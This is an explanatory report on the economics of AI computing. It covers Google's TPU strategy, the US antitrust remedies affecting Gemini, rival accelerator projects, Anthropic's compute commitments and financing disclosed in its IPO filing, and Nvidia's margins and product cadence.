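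Alphabet expects capital spending of about $200 billion in 2026 and $300 billion in 2027. At its third-quarter rate, cash from operations would be $169 billion a year, which is $131 billion less than the planned spending for 2027. That cash will probably grow, since Alphabet's revenue is rising by a quarter each year, but it would have to grow by 77% to cover the spending. Alphabet has also taken on obligations that it can't easily reduce if demand falls. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) notes that Alphabet's quarterly filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments that run past 2031. That is a little over two years of revenue at the current rate.

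A developer that rents can also get stuck in long contracts, but it doesn't have to pay to design a chip or build a data centre before it has customers. Google can afford these costs mainly because of advertising. Search and related business brought in $63.4 billion in the quarter, about half of Alphabet's revenue.

### A ready audience, and a court judgment

Google can introduce Gemini to people who already use its products. Search has an AI Mode, most of the world's smartphones run Android, and Google has built Gemini into Workspace, its office suite, which includes Gmail and Docs. The Gemini app had 650 million monthly users in the third quarter of 2025, 950 million in the second quarter of 2026 and more than a billion in the third.

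Rijo also cites figures from the measurement company Comscore on seven AI assistants in the United States. Between January and June 2026, Gemini's share of all prompts rose from 17% to 30%, while ChatGPT's fell from 70% to 50%. Comscore didn't publish the size of its panel or a margin of error. The figures fit the idea that distribution matters, but better models could also explain Gemini's rise. The other five assistants' combined share also rose, from 13% to 20%, though some of them have nowhere near Google's reach. OpenAI built the largest audience of any assistant without owning a phone operating system or a search engine.

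A large audience is also worth less if it brings in little money. In its results, Alphabet gives no figures for the Gemini app's revenue, subscribers or daily use. Its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the plan for AI in Search was to build the experience first, "followed by monetization".

US competition law now limits how Google can use its reach. In August 2024 a federal court in Washington found that Google had illegally maintained monopolies in general search and search text advertising through exclusive contracts with companies that distribute its search engine. By the time Judge Amit Mehta chose remedies, chatbots were competing with search engines. He therefore wanted to keep Google from extending its dominance in search to generative AI, as he explained in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion* (2025).

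Mehta set out the rules on the same day, 5 December 2025, in the US District Court for the District of Columbia's *Final Judgment* (2025). Consider a company that sells Android phones in the United States and wants Google Play, the standard app store:

- Google can't require the company to install Gemini in return for a licence for Google Play or any other Google app.
- Google can't pay the company to keep ChatGPT or another rival assistant off its phones.
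- Google can pay for Gemini to have a prominent place, but the contract must end within a year. The payment can't depend on whether the company also takes Search or Chrome, or on what it does with its other phones.

Similar rules apply to Apple. Google can pay to be the default in Safari, Apple's browser, but can't make that payment depend on also being the default in Siri, Apple's voice assistant. Apple must remain free to promote rivals of both Search and Gemini.

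The one-year limit on default contracts is probably the most useful rule for other AI developers. Bloomberg Law's *Google Must Limit Default Contracts to One Year, Judge Rules* (2025) points out that renegotiation gives them a chance each year to compete for the best places on a device. They still have to outbid Google. The judge rejected a complete ban on payments because he expected it to harm third parties, and refused to order the sale of Chrome.

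The judgment also lets qualifying competitors buy a list of the pages in Google's search index and some of the user data behind its ranking systems, for only what it costs Google to supply them. They may use this data in AI products. OpenAI could qualify. Mehta named it, along with Microsoft and DuckDuckGo, as a company that would have no trouble renewing its status each year. Google doesn't have to hand over its algorithms or its finished language models.

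These rules leave much of the advantage of integration intact. The prohibitions apply to Google's deals with other companies, so Google can still put Gemini into its own search page. They also cover only AI products for which answering a wide range of questions is a main function. Mehta chose this definition partly because the enforcers' broader one would have included AI features in Gmail, Drive and Photos that are unrelated to looking up information. Much of what Gemini does in Workspace therefore seems to fall outside the judgment.

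Critics consider this too weak. In *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (2026), Vaheesan complains that judges keep finding Google guilty but leave it with its "competitive weapons". He was writing after a second judge had declined to break up Google's advertising technology business, and he works at the Open Markets Institute, which filed briefs in support of the government. Gemini's growth since the judgment doesn't show whether the critics are right, because the user figures are worldwide and the rules apply only in the United States.

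The remedies are due to last six years, according to Mondaq's *Antitrust Remedies in United States v Google*, but both sides have appealed. The government wants the appeals court to stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). The states argue, in a brief quoted in Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*, that Google otherwise remains "free to buy tomorrow's defaults" with the profits of its illegal conduct. Google asked the court in October 2026 to overturn the monopoly finding, which would remove the basis for the restrictions on Gemini.

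Both sides in the Google search appeal asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026, according to Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal*. The appeal was still open in early December. The parties also disagree in the lower court about how to carry out the remedies. Law360's *Google Says DOJ Overreaching With Proposed Antitrust Fixes* reports Google's claim that the enforcers' proposals go beyond what the judge ordered.

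### Companies that own part of the stack

Other large AI companies have also tried to design accelerators, with mixed results. The table lists the latest milestones they had announced by spring 2026.

| Company | Chip | Status | Volume | Main use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Trainium | Second generation in wide use, third on offer since December 2025 | About 1.4 million second-generation chips by February 2026 | Training and running Claude, other cloud customers |
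| Microsoft | Maia 200 | In use since January 2026 | Not disclosed | Inference for OpenAI's models and Microsoft's Copilot |
| Meta | MTIA | In use | Hundreds of thousands by March 2026 | Ranking posts and advertisements |
| OpenAI | Chip designed with Broadcom | First racks planned for the second half of 2026 | 10 gigawatts planned by the end of 2029 | OpenAI's own models |
| SpaceX | Chips from a planned factory, Terafab | Announced in March 2026 | None yet | Intended for SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla |

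Amazon has come closest to Google's combination of chips, cloud and products. It bought the chip designer Annapurna Labs in 2015 and announced Trainium in December 2020. The first chips became generally available in October 2022, but cloud customers were slow to adopt them. In 2024 Business Insider reported, citing an internal document, that customers' use of Trainium in the previous year had been about 0.5% of their use of Nvidia's GPUs. Trainium lacked a large customer until Anthropic adopted it. In October 2025 Amazon opened a group of data centres for Anthropic with nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips. Amazon owns the chip and the cloud, but much of the demand depends on Anthropic's Claude, which is far more prominent than Amazon's own Nova models.

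Microsoft announced its first accelerator, Maia 100, in 2023 but made little use of it. The Information reported in June 2025 that its successor was at least six months late, partly because of design changes and staff departures. Some of the changes came from OpenAI, whose models the chip was supposed to run. Microsoft introduced the successor as Maia 200 in January 2026 and promised 30% better performance per dollar than the newest hardware it already had.

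Meta abandoned an early inference chip in 2022 after a disappointing small-scale test and ordered billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia's GPUs instead, according to Reuters. It did better with its MTIA chips, which it first used for a narrower task, choosing what to show on Facebook and Instagram. Meta does this work at a huge scale, and the work changes slowly and needs little of a GPU's flexibility. Meta planned later versions for generative AI. It has no public cloud for renting out spare chips.

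OpenAI has a very large workload and a popular product, but it started designing chips late. In October 2025 it agreed with Broadcom to install 10 gigawatts of accelerators of its own design. They announced this target before any racks were running, so it is better evidence of OpenAI's expected needs than of how well the chip works.

SpaceX owns enormous data centres but trains its Grok models on Nvidia's GPUs. It took over the AI developer xAI, another company in Elon Musk's group, in February 2026. Musk's earlier attempt at a training chip, Tesla's Dojo, ended in August 2025 when Tesla disbanded the team. His Terafab plan is more ambitious than any of the others because it includes a chip factory, which even Google doesn't have.

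Like Google's first TPU, the successful chips in this group had a large and fairly predictable workload early on. Trainium ran Claude, and MTIA handled ranking. Microsoft had a bigger cloud than Google but still struggled, partly because another company designed the most important models.

### Do owners have better models?

Owning the full stack does not seem to be decisive, since Google's rivals held the top scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index in November 2026. The index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into a single scale. *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026 gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a record score of 174. The previous record, 169, belonged to OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A week later, Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's newer GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly drawn level with Claude.

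Two weeks earlier, Google had announced Gemini 4 Carbon, which came first on another AI index, though Google initially gave access only to a group of trusted cybersecurity defenders. The lead changes so often that a single month's ranking is weak evidence about the benefits of owning chips or clouds.

Still, the ranking is good evidence that a developer can build a leading model without owning a full stack, but weaker evidence that ownership doesn't help. Anthropic trains partly on TPUs, so it is paying for some of Google's hardware advantage. The companies also differ in research skill, data and training methods, and nobody can observe how good Gemini would be if Google had to rent its chips.

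The mechanisms described above should give a developer more computing for the same money and more users for the same model, but they don't directly lead to a better model. A developer can make up for expensive chips by raising more capital, as Anthropic and OpenAI have done, as long as investors are willing. The difference in cost would matter more if funding became scarce or if competition pushed the price of AI services down towards the cost of computing. Google could then stay profitable at prices that would cause losses for a company that pays the margins of a chip supplier and a cloud provider.

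### What ownership costs

Designing a chip costs about the same whether a company makes ten thousand or a million of them. Suppose an accelerator and its software cost $2 billion to develop. By SemiAnalysis's 2026 estimates, a GB200 costs its owner $1.84 an hour and an Ironwood costs Google $1.03, or about $1.12 after adjusting for Ironwood's slightly lower speed. That saves 72 cents an hour, or about $25,000 per chip over four years. If the Ironwood estimate leaves out Google's own design costs, the project would pay for itself after about 80,000 chips. If Google made only 20,000, the development cost would be $100,000 per chip, four times the saving.

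Google is far beyond the break-even point, since Anthropic alone agreed to rent 600,000 Ironwoods. A smaller developer is not, and its chip may also fail. Meta in 2022 and Tesla in 2025 had paid for engineers and test chips and still had to buy GPUs. The saving can also shrink during development, because the finished chip has to be compared with the GPU Nvidia is selling by then. Vera Rubin costs less per operation than GB200, so the break-even point against it is considerably higher.

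The designer also has to guess what models will need several years later. Ironwood, for example, lacks 4-bit hardware, which can make it the more expensive choice. A customer who rents can switch to a better chip when the contract ends, but the owner of a million unsuitable chips has to find other work for them or accept the loss. Managers may also keep using an inferior chip because the company has already paid for it.

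Google has a similar problem with its products, because a good AI answer can replace a search that would have shown advertisements. Search revenue grew by 19% in the first quarter of 2026, 17% in the second and 12% in the third. The third-quarter growth came from users clicking on 8% more ads than a year before and advertisers paying 4% more per click. David Wagner of Aptus Capital Advisors, an investor quoted by Gerut, described a fear that AI was "cannibalizing the franchise". Three quarters are too few to show that AI caused the slowdown. But unlike OpenAI and Anthropic, Google has to consider how each improvement to its assistant affects its search business, which is its main source of income.

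An integrated company's divisions also compete for the same chips. Google's researchers want them for the next Gemini model, the Search and Gemini app teams need them to answer users, and the cloud division has customers who would pay to use them. Executives decide who gets the chips, whereas a market would allocate them by price, so the division with the most influence may win over the one with the most valuable use.

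Google can move chips between its own products and its cloud business, and it may have done so in October 2026. On 9 October it removed two of the three models available to free Gemini accounts, leaving only the weakest, Flash-Lite. Four days later it released Gemini 4 Argon to consumers on paid plans only. Google gave no reason for the first change, and it may have just wanted more people to subscribe. Either way, it can use any chips no longer needed for free users to serve subscribers or cloud customers.

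## Why does Google sell TPUs to its rivals, and what do they risk by buying?

Google sells TPUs to rivals because it earns money on them, spreads the cost of designing them over more chips and gets demanding outside users to test them. But the sales also strengthen companies that compete with Gemini and leave Google with fewer chips for itself. Buyers get more computing power, but they take on bills they can't easily cancel and depend on a supplier that competes with them. Anthropic is the best-documented case, because it had to disclose its contracts before it went public in November 2026.

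### Google's side of the bargain

SemiAnalysis estimated in 2025 that Google earns 32 cents an hour on each Ironwood chip it rents to Anthropic, which comes to $1.7 billion a year for 600,000 chips. Anthropic has since committed to a minimum spend on Google's cloud, which *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) averages out at about $16.5 billion a year. If Google still keeps a fifth of the price, it would earn $3.3 billion a year from Anthropic. That is useful but not decisive, since Google Cloud made $11.1 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

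Outside sales also spread the fixed cost of each TPU design over more chips. Outside customers run different models and don't have Google's internal tools, so they find faults that Google's own teams miss. And a leading AI lab that trains on TPUs is a better advertisement than any benchmark Google publishes.

The case against selling is that Anthropic's Claude competes directly with Google's Gemini. How much Google loses by selling depends on what Anthropic would do without TPUs. Anthropic also uses Amazon's Trainium and Nvidia's GPUs, and in 2026 it agreed to spend up to $120.5 billion on Nvidia-based computing from SpaceX. If Google had refused to sell, Anthropic would probably have ordered more from the others. A refusal would hurt Anthropic badly only if every other supplier had sold out, which is also when Google's own teams would most want the chips.

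Google also owns part of Anthropic, so it gains something when Claude wins a customer from Gemini. It bought about $10 billion of non-voting shares under a March 2026 agreement, according to *Who Anthropic Pays, and Who Pays Anthropic* (Zinner, 2026). The agreement caps its stake at 14.99%, though Google can waive the cap. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the holders of its non-voting stock as mainly "strategic business partners". Google therefore shares in Anthropic's profits but has no vote on how Anthropic uses the chips.

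### Ways to buy

Most customers still rent TPUs by the hour in Google's cloud. Google owns and runs the machines and bears the risk that they sit idle. It also installs TPU systems in customers' buildings, which suits a bank or trading firm that wants to keep its data on site.

Google also has a venture with Blackstone, an investment company, to supply TPU computing, and Oracle is due to offer TPUs in its cloud from 2027. Google gives up part of the margin in these arrangements, but it reaches more buyers without paying for every data centre itself.

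Anthropic also buys complete racks from Broadcom and runs them outside Google's cloud. No other customer is publicly known to do this on a very large scale.

### Anthropic's TPU deals

In October 2025 Anthropic announced that it would use up to one million TPUs. It valued the deal at tens of billions of dollars and expected well over a gigawatt of capacity in 2026. Patel and colleagues at SemiAnalysis estimated that Broadcom would sell Anthropic 400,000 Ironwood TPUs in finished racks for about $10 billion, and that Google would rent it the other 600,000 for about $42 billion. At $1.60 an hour per chip, renting 600,000 chips costs $8.4 billion a year, so $42 billion would pay for five years.

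Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, confirmed the $10 billion order in December 2025 and disclosed another for $11 billion. The rental figures remain estimates.

On these numbers, a TPU costs $25,000 to buy and $70,000 to rent for five years, but the buyer must also pay for power, a building, financing and repairs. SemiAnalysis later estimated that a purchased Ironwood costs $1.21 an hour with those expenses included, or $53,000 over five years. Buying would then save about a quarter of the rental cost, provided Anthropic still has a use for the chip in its fifth year.

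In April 2026 Anthropic (2026) announced a second agreement with Google and Broadcom, for "multiple gigawatts" of next-generation TPUs that start to arrive in 2027. InterCapital's *meet the father of claude* puts the capacity at about 3.5 gigawatts. Anthropic said its annualized revenue had grown from about $9 billion at the end of 2025 to more than $30 billion. It also called Amazon its "primary cloud provider and training partner", so even a deal of this size did not mean Anthropic would rely on TPUs alone.

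### What the $900 billion covers

Before Anthropic sold its shares, it had to file a prospectus, a document that tells investors about a company's finances and risks. Journalists drew very different totals for its computing commitments from the drafts and amendments:

| Total | Where it comes from | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| $542–567 billion | Forlini, 26 October | $417 billion of contracts that start in 2026 or 2027, plus $125–150 billion of later TPU capacity |
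| Up to $750 billion | Parekh, 21 October | An unpublished draft, including up to $150 billion still under negotiation |
| $800 billion | Downing, 29 October | TPU and GPU contracts |
| $895.4 billion | Anthropic's amendment of 2 November | Signed purchases and leases, without the later TPU capacity |
| $900.9 billion | Anthropic's amendment of 10 November | The same, updated |

The lowest total appears to omit whole contracts. Forlini describes the $417 billion as a deal that Anthropic signed on 31 December 2025, but many of Anthropic's largest contracts date from 2026, so 31 December is more likely an accounting date than a signing date. In the October filing, Anthropic's minimum payments to Google, Amazon and Microsoft came to $269.4 billion. If those payments and the SpaceX contracts are separate from the $417 billion, the combined total is about $807 billion. That is close to the total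 in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026), though the match may be a coincidence.

The figures also grew from one report to the next. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, gives $111 billion for Google's cloud, while the October filing gives $114.5 billion and the November amendment $121.3 billion. Microsoft's share began as a $30 billion commitment in November 2025, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*, and was 50% larger a year later.

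According to the definition quoted in Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, the $895.4 billion includes leases as well as purchases, and "substantially all" of it relates to computing and infrastructure. The figure excludes the extra TPUs that Anthropic has agreed to take between 2028 and 2031, because their price depends on how much capacity arrives and on what terms. With those TPUs, the November total would pass $1 trillion.

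These are the largest contracts with published terms:

| Supplier | Amount | Period | Main chips | Can Anthropic leave? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's cloud | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | TPU | Only after a serious breach by Google |
| Broadcom equipment lease | $125.2 billion | Five years | TPU | A default can make much of the rent due at once |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Trainium | Only after a serious breach by Amazon |
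| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to mid-2033 | Nvidia GPU | After a serious breach, or for capacity Microsoft hasn't delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | 2026 to 2029 | Nvidia GPU | Yes, with 90 days' notice from early 2027 |
| Google and others, later capacity | $125–150 billion | 2028 to 2031 | TPU | Amount depends on delivery and other conditions |

The firmest part is the $276.2 billion for the three big clouds, which Anthropic owes even if it leaves the machines idle. If it bought only $100 billion of computing from Google by July 2033, it would still have to pay the other $21.3 billion, subject to some adjustments and exceptions in the contract.

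TPUs account for $246.5 billion of the total in the table if all of the Google cloud contract goes to them, or $371.5–396.5 billion if the later capacity is included. The other chips account for up to $275.4 billion. Anthropic is committing more money to TPUs than to any other type of chip, but is spending enough on Trainium and GPUs to keep both as serious alternatives.

The first five rows add up to $521.9 billion, which leaves at least $373 billion of the $895.4 billion for other contracts. These include deals with smaller cloud companies and long leases on data centres. Akamai, a company best known for speeding up websites, has a seven-year contract worth about $11.6 billion. Parekh lists up to $86 billion for the neoclouds Nscale and Lambda.

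Some of this spending is uncertain. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) counts $213.8 billion in arrangements that either party may be able to end or that still depend on a supplier's financing, buildings or permits. If the $895.4 billion includes that sum, subtracting it leaves about $682 billion, which may still include spending on SpaceX capacity that Anthropic can give up.

### The SpaceX bridge

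Anthropic's demand grew faster than its long-term suppliers could deliver, so it rented computing at short notice. In the third quarter of 2026 this cost $5.0 billion, about as much as half of its whole computing and infrastructure bill of $9.9 billion. Rijo quotes Anthropic's explanation that such capacity costs "significantly more" than comparable computing under its long contracts. The company made an operating loss of $567 million that quarter, after a profit of $974 million in the previous one. (Donation matching, a separate $2.0 billion charge, also contributed.)

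The SpaceX contracts give Anthropic computing capacity before most of the new TPUs arrive. Payments should reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX has delivered all of it, which Anthropic expects in December 2026. Either side can give 90 days' notice to terminate, starting in January 2027 for one agreement and March 2027 for the other. If Anthropic gave notice as soon as it could, it would pay at most about $15.5 billion for January to May 2027, compared with $37.2 billion for a full year.

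SpaceX can use the same clause, and it could want its GPUs back for its own Grok models before Anthropic's next TPUs are running. But although SpaceX has the easiest legal exit, it would lose a lot of money by taking it. *Adding it Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) puts the yearly value of each contract at 63% of the supplier's revenue for SpaceX, 39% for Broadcom and only about 4% for Alphabet. On that evidence, Google could lose Anthropic's business with little damage to its total revenue.

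### Anthropic Direct

Anthropic wants to rely less on competitors' clouds. Under a plan it calls Anthropic Direct, partners find the land and power and run the data centres, and Anthropic leases the computing equipment. It expects this arrangement to account for a growing share of its investment and to be cheaper in the long run.

The plan removes the cloud company's margin and some of its view into Anthropic's work, but Anthropic still depends on Google's chip designs and Broadcom's hardware. The plan also commits Anthropic to buildings for longer than to chips. The TPU lease runs for five years, while Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* describes a twenty-year lease on about 401 megawatts of data center capacity in Kentucky. To avoid paying rent on empty halls, Anthropic will have to refill such a building with new chips several times or find another tenant.

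### How to lease $63 billion of chips

An AI developer that bought all its TPUs would need tens of billions of dollars before the first chip did any work. Anthropic instead uses a special-purpose company, a new firm that exists only to own and lease the equipment. Broadcom's *Bank of America, Blackstone, Citi and Morgan Stanley Announce Landmark $63 Billion* (2026) describes the largest such deal, which works as follows:

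1. Banks and Blackstone provide the financing. The three banks arrange the first-lien loans, which have first claim on the company's assets. Blackstone commits money to the second-lien loans, which come next in line and therefore carry more risk.
2. The special-purpose company uses the money to buy accelerators and network equipment from Broadcom.
3. It leases the equipment to Anthropic, with deliveries from 2027.
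4. Anthropic's rent repays the lenders.
5. Broadcom provides "residual value support" for an amount equal to the first-lien loans. In plain terms, it promises to cover a loss if the used equipment turns out to be worth too little.

Suppose that such a company still owes $60 million on first-lien loans and $20 million on second-lien loans when Anthropic stops paying, and that the used TPUs sell for $45 million. The first-lien lenders get the $45 million, and Broadcom pays the missing $15 million. The second-lien lenders lose everything. If the chips sold for $70 million instead, the first-lien lenders would get their $60 million from the sale, Broadcom would pay nothing and the second-lien lenders would recover half their money. (The real contract will have more conditions than this.)

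The promise makes the loans safer and therefore cheaper, and Broadcom gets to sell more chips. But Anthropic is most likely to default if demand for AI falls, so Broadcom would probably have to pay when its new orders were shrinking and used TPUs were worth little. Few companies have software that runs well on TPUs, so used TPUs probably have fewer buyers than used Nvidia GPUs.

An earlier deal had a similar structure. *Anthropic's S-1*, published by Augment in June 2026, described plans for about $36 billion of debt to buy TPUs for data centres in four US states, but could not confirm that the deal had closed. Cape Fear Advisors have since found a vehicle of this kind, with about $35 billion of debt, in other companies' accounts. Broadcom guarantees $29 billion of that debt, or 83%.

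Broadcom also lets Anthropic delay some of its rent. Anthropic can cover about a third of its $125.2 billion lease with notes instead of cash, according to *Exclusive-Broadcom to lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease its chips*, a Reuters report published by KSL. The notes are debt that Anthropic owes Broadcom with interest, and they can later turn into Anthropic shares.

The interest is high. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*, gives a normal rate of 9% a year, or 13% for notes issued during a period of breach. Anthropic doesn't pay this interest in cash each quarter but adds it to the debt. After five years, a $1 billion note would grow to

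$$1\times\left(1+\frac{0.09}{4}\right)^{20}=1.56\text{ billion dollars}$$

At 13%, it would grow to $1.90 billion. The notes are therefore useful in a temporary cash shortage but an expensive way to pay for chips. They may also be hard to use in a crisis. Anthropic warns that some defaults could make much of its lease debt due immediately and restrict its access to the $42 billion at the same time.

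Google guarantees some of the data centre rent owed by Fluidstack, the neocloud that sets up Anthropic's TPUs, because lenders might not trust Fluidstack to pay for a decade or more. In 2025 Google agreed to back about $3.2 billion of Fluidstack's obligations to TeraWulf and $1.4 billion of those to Cipher Mining, and received rights to buy shares in both data centre companies. If Fluidstack failed to pay, Google would have to cover the shortfall up to those limits, so it carries some of the risk of Anthropic's expansion even where it doesn't own the chips or the data centre.

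Google and Amazon have offered Anthropic money as well. Zinner reports that Anthropic can ask Google for up to $20 billion more by the end of 2030. To get it, Anthropic has to meet revenue targets and conditions linked to some of its computing contracts, and Google can delay the money tied to revenue. Amazon offers up to $15 billion in $5 billion steps, each dependent on a milestone for computing capacity. Critics call such arrangements circular because a supplier's investment returns to it as revenue. The computers are real and Anthropic's customers pay for much of their use, but the orders are weaker evidence of independent demand than orders from a customer that spends only its own money.

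### Can Anthropic pay?

Anthropic can almost certainly pay for its compute commitments over the next year. EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026. Sean calculates that Anthropic had about $146.7 billion in cash, short-term investments and unused credit at the start of that period, before it raised any money from the public.

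Anthropic's commitments will be harder to meet after the first year. It expects to incur $451.6 billion of them by the end of 2030, including $70.7 billion in the first year. The remaining $381 billion or so is spread over three and a quarter years, or about $117 billion a year. In the third quarter of 2026, computing and infrastructure took 58% of Anthropic's revenue. To keep that share constant, it would need revenue of about $202 billion a year, about three times its third-quarter annual rate of $68 billion.

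This is plausible, given that Anthropic's quarterly revenue rose from $1.4 billion to $17.0 billion in a year. But Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic can't leave its suppliers, even though its own customers can leave at any time. If third-quarter revenue had been 30% lower, the same computing bill would have taken 83% of it instead of 58%.

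Downing reports that most of Anthropic's computing spending in the first half of 2026 went on research and development and less than a third on serving customers. If Anthropic got into trouble, it could cut research first, as companies normally do. But under minimum-payment contracts, running fewer experiments would free chips without saving much money, so Anthropic would have to find paying work for them.

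Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has also described the opposite danger, that a developer that orders too little computing loses customers to competitors. He said in December 2025 that Anthropic plans around a low-growth scenario, near the 10th percentile of its forecasts. If those forecasts are sound, revenue has about a one-in-ten chance of falling short of the plan. The forecasts are hard to check because no company has grown this fast from this size.

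### Suppliers that compete

Anthropic warns investors that Google, Amazon and Microsoft could "prioritize their own compute needs". The three companies also learn how much computing Anthropic has ordered and for when, which could help them plan their own models and prices. Anthropic also sees "potential conflicts of interest" at Broadcom, because Broadcom supplies its hardware, sets prices and lends it money.

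Companies have to list even unlikely risks in a prospectus, so the warning isn't evidence that Google has mistreated Anthropic. Google would also risk a large contract and its reputation with every other TPU customer if it switched off a competitor's machines.

Subtler favouritism is more plausible. Google's researchers can start adapting Gemini to a new TPU while it is still being designed, and Google decides which customers get scarce extra capacity first. If a delivery is late, a contract may excuse the customer from paying, as Microsoft's does for undelivered capacity. Such a clause would protect Anthropic's cash, but Anthropic would still lack the chips it needs to train its next model on time.

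The US Federal Trade Commission, which enforces competition law, studied such conflicts before most of these contracts existed. *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers*, a staff report published in January 2025, is based on information obtained through legal orders about Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. The staff found that the cloud companies had received shares or part of the developers' revenue, and in some cases rights to be consulted, to exercise some control or to limit the developer's work with others. The developers had to spend much of the investment on their investor's cloud. The partners also exchanged sensitive information, including financial and technical data.

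The FTC's staff had three main concerns. Other AI developers might find it harder to get computing and skilled engineers. The partner developer might face higher costs to switch cloud providers. And the cloud company might learn things about AI development that its competitors could not. The staff described possible harm but did not conclude that any partnership was illegal.

Anthropic's 2026 contracts give it TPUs, Trainium and GPUs from several suppliers, so it can move a job to another cloud when one supplier is late or expensive. But the contracts also commit it to $276.2 billion of minimum spending that it can't move, so it can switch suppliers mostly for growth beyond those minimums. The concern about information remains, and three of Anthropic's competitors now each see part of its plans.

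### Meta and OpenAI

For other large rivals, the evidence is much weaker. The news site The Information reported in November 2025 that Meta was negotiating to rent TPUs in Google's cloud from 2026 and to install them in its own data centres from 2027. In February 2026 it reported that Meta had signed a multi-year rental agreement worth several billion dollars and was still discussing a purchase. Google's public work with Meta on TorchTPU fits these reports but doesn't confirm the price, the number of chips or any purchase.

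Meta would take a smaller risk than Anthropic. It earns its money from advertising, has its own data centres and MTIA chips, and could use Nvidia's GPUs if the TPUs it ordered didn't meet its needs. Google would still learn something about the computing plans of its biggest competitor in online advertising.

OpenAI's case is the least certain. Reuters reported in June 2025 that the company had begun renting TPUs. OpenAI replied that it was testing some but had no plans to use them on a large scale. Later press reports said it planned to buy TPUs, which would be a change of course, but such reports are weaker evidence than a published contract. OpenAI also has large commitments to Nvidia and is developing its own chip. A test requires little of OpenAI and gives it a credible alternative when it negotiates with other suppliers, so neither the test nor the reported plan is good evidence that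 it will depend on Google.

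## How does Nvidia defend its position?

Nvidia brings out a new system every year, sells whole racks through nearly every cloud, orders scarce parts years ahead and uses its own money and credit to help customers build. Competition from TPUs has not yet forced it to make a general price cut, and its gross margin was still about 75% in the quarter to October 2026. Its largest promise to a customer, worth up to $105 billion, helps OpenAI lease a data centre that will run almost entirely on Nvidia's equipment.

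### What a 75% margin means

Nvidia reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, 103% more than a year earlier. Data centres brought in $107.6 billion of it. The gross margin, the share of revenue left after the direct cost of the products, was 74.8%, so Nvidia still charged about four times that cost on average.

Nvidia's margin was 73.4% a year earlier, so the company kept its pricing power while Google was signing up large outside customers for TPUs. TPUs could still be putting pressure on Nvidia without lowering its margin. When chips are scarce, a customer who would prefer a TPU may buy a GPU because no TPU is available. And if Anthropic orders TPUs instead of GPUs, Nvidia loses revenue, but its margin on its other sales stays the same.

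Nvidia's average margin can also hide discounts to a few customers. On its November earnings call, Nvidia said it expected the main frontier AI labs to provide about 15% of its data-centre revenue this year (东方财富网, *英伟达财报电话会*, 2026, a translation of the call). If those labs paid 30% less than everyone else, the $15 they contribute to every $100 of revenue would be $21.43 at full price. Without the discount, the margin would be 76.3% instead of 74.8%. A discount big enough to sway OpenAI would therefore lower the company's margin by only 1.5 percentage points. Nvidia says it charges all customers the same prices.

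The high margin also lets Nvidia give up some profit to keep customers. If it cut every price by a third and sold the same number of chips, its margin would still be 62%. But in the October quarter this would have cost it $38.6 billion, half of its operating income. Helping only the few customers most likely to leave costs much less.

### A new system every year

Vera Rubin brought in nearly $20 billion in its first quarter of volume shipments, the fastest start of any Nvidia product. Kerravala (2026) reports in *What we learned from Nvidia's first earnings call without Jensen Huang* that hyperscalers got it into production in about a month, half the time the previous generation needed. Nvidia plans to follow it with Vera Rubin Ultra in 2027 and a new generation, Feynman, in 2028.

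This pace matters because Google's chips have tended to arrive later than comparable Nvidia chips. Patel and colleagues note that Trillium came close to the H100's arithmetic speed two years after the H100 arrived. Ironwood came close to Blackwell after about one year. The yearly cycle protects Nvidia less if Google keeps shortening this delay.

In November 2025, after reports that Meta might buy TPUs, Nvidia publicly called itself "a generation ahead of the industry", according to Tom's Hardware's *Google TPUs garner attention as AI chip alternative* (2025). The claim exaggerated Nvidia's lead in 8-bit speed and memory bandwidth, where Google's Ironwood was only about 8% behind Nvidia's GB200. A year later the claim was closer to the truth, because Nvidia's Vera Rubin was shipping and Google still listed its eighth-generation TPUs as coming soon.

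Rapid releases could also hurt Nvidia's customers by making last year's GPUs less valuable. So far the shortage has prevented this. On the November call, Nvidia said some customers had renewed multi-year rentals of Hopper GPUs at up to twice the original price, and the rental price of a B300 had risen by more than 60% since its launch. These prices reassure cloud companies and their lenders, but rents could fall quickly if supply caught up with demand.

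### Racks, clouds and early orders

Selling whole racks raises Nvidia's revenue per GPU. State of AI's *Nvidia Just Guaranteed $105 Billion of OpenAI's Rent* (2026) reports an estimate by Nvidia co-founder Jensen Huang that one generation of equipment for OpenAI's planned Ohio campus would contain about 1.5 million GPUs and bring in $150–200 billion. That is $100,000 to $133,000 per GPU, including its share of the CPUs, switches and other equipment. A competitor with a cheaper processor must also supply the rest of the system or find partners who can. Google has done this with its pods, but a company designing its first accelerator would find it much harder.

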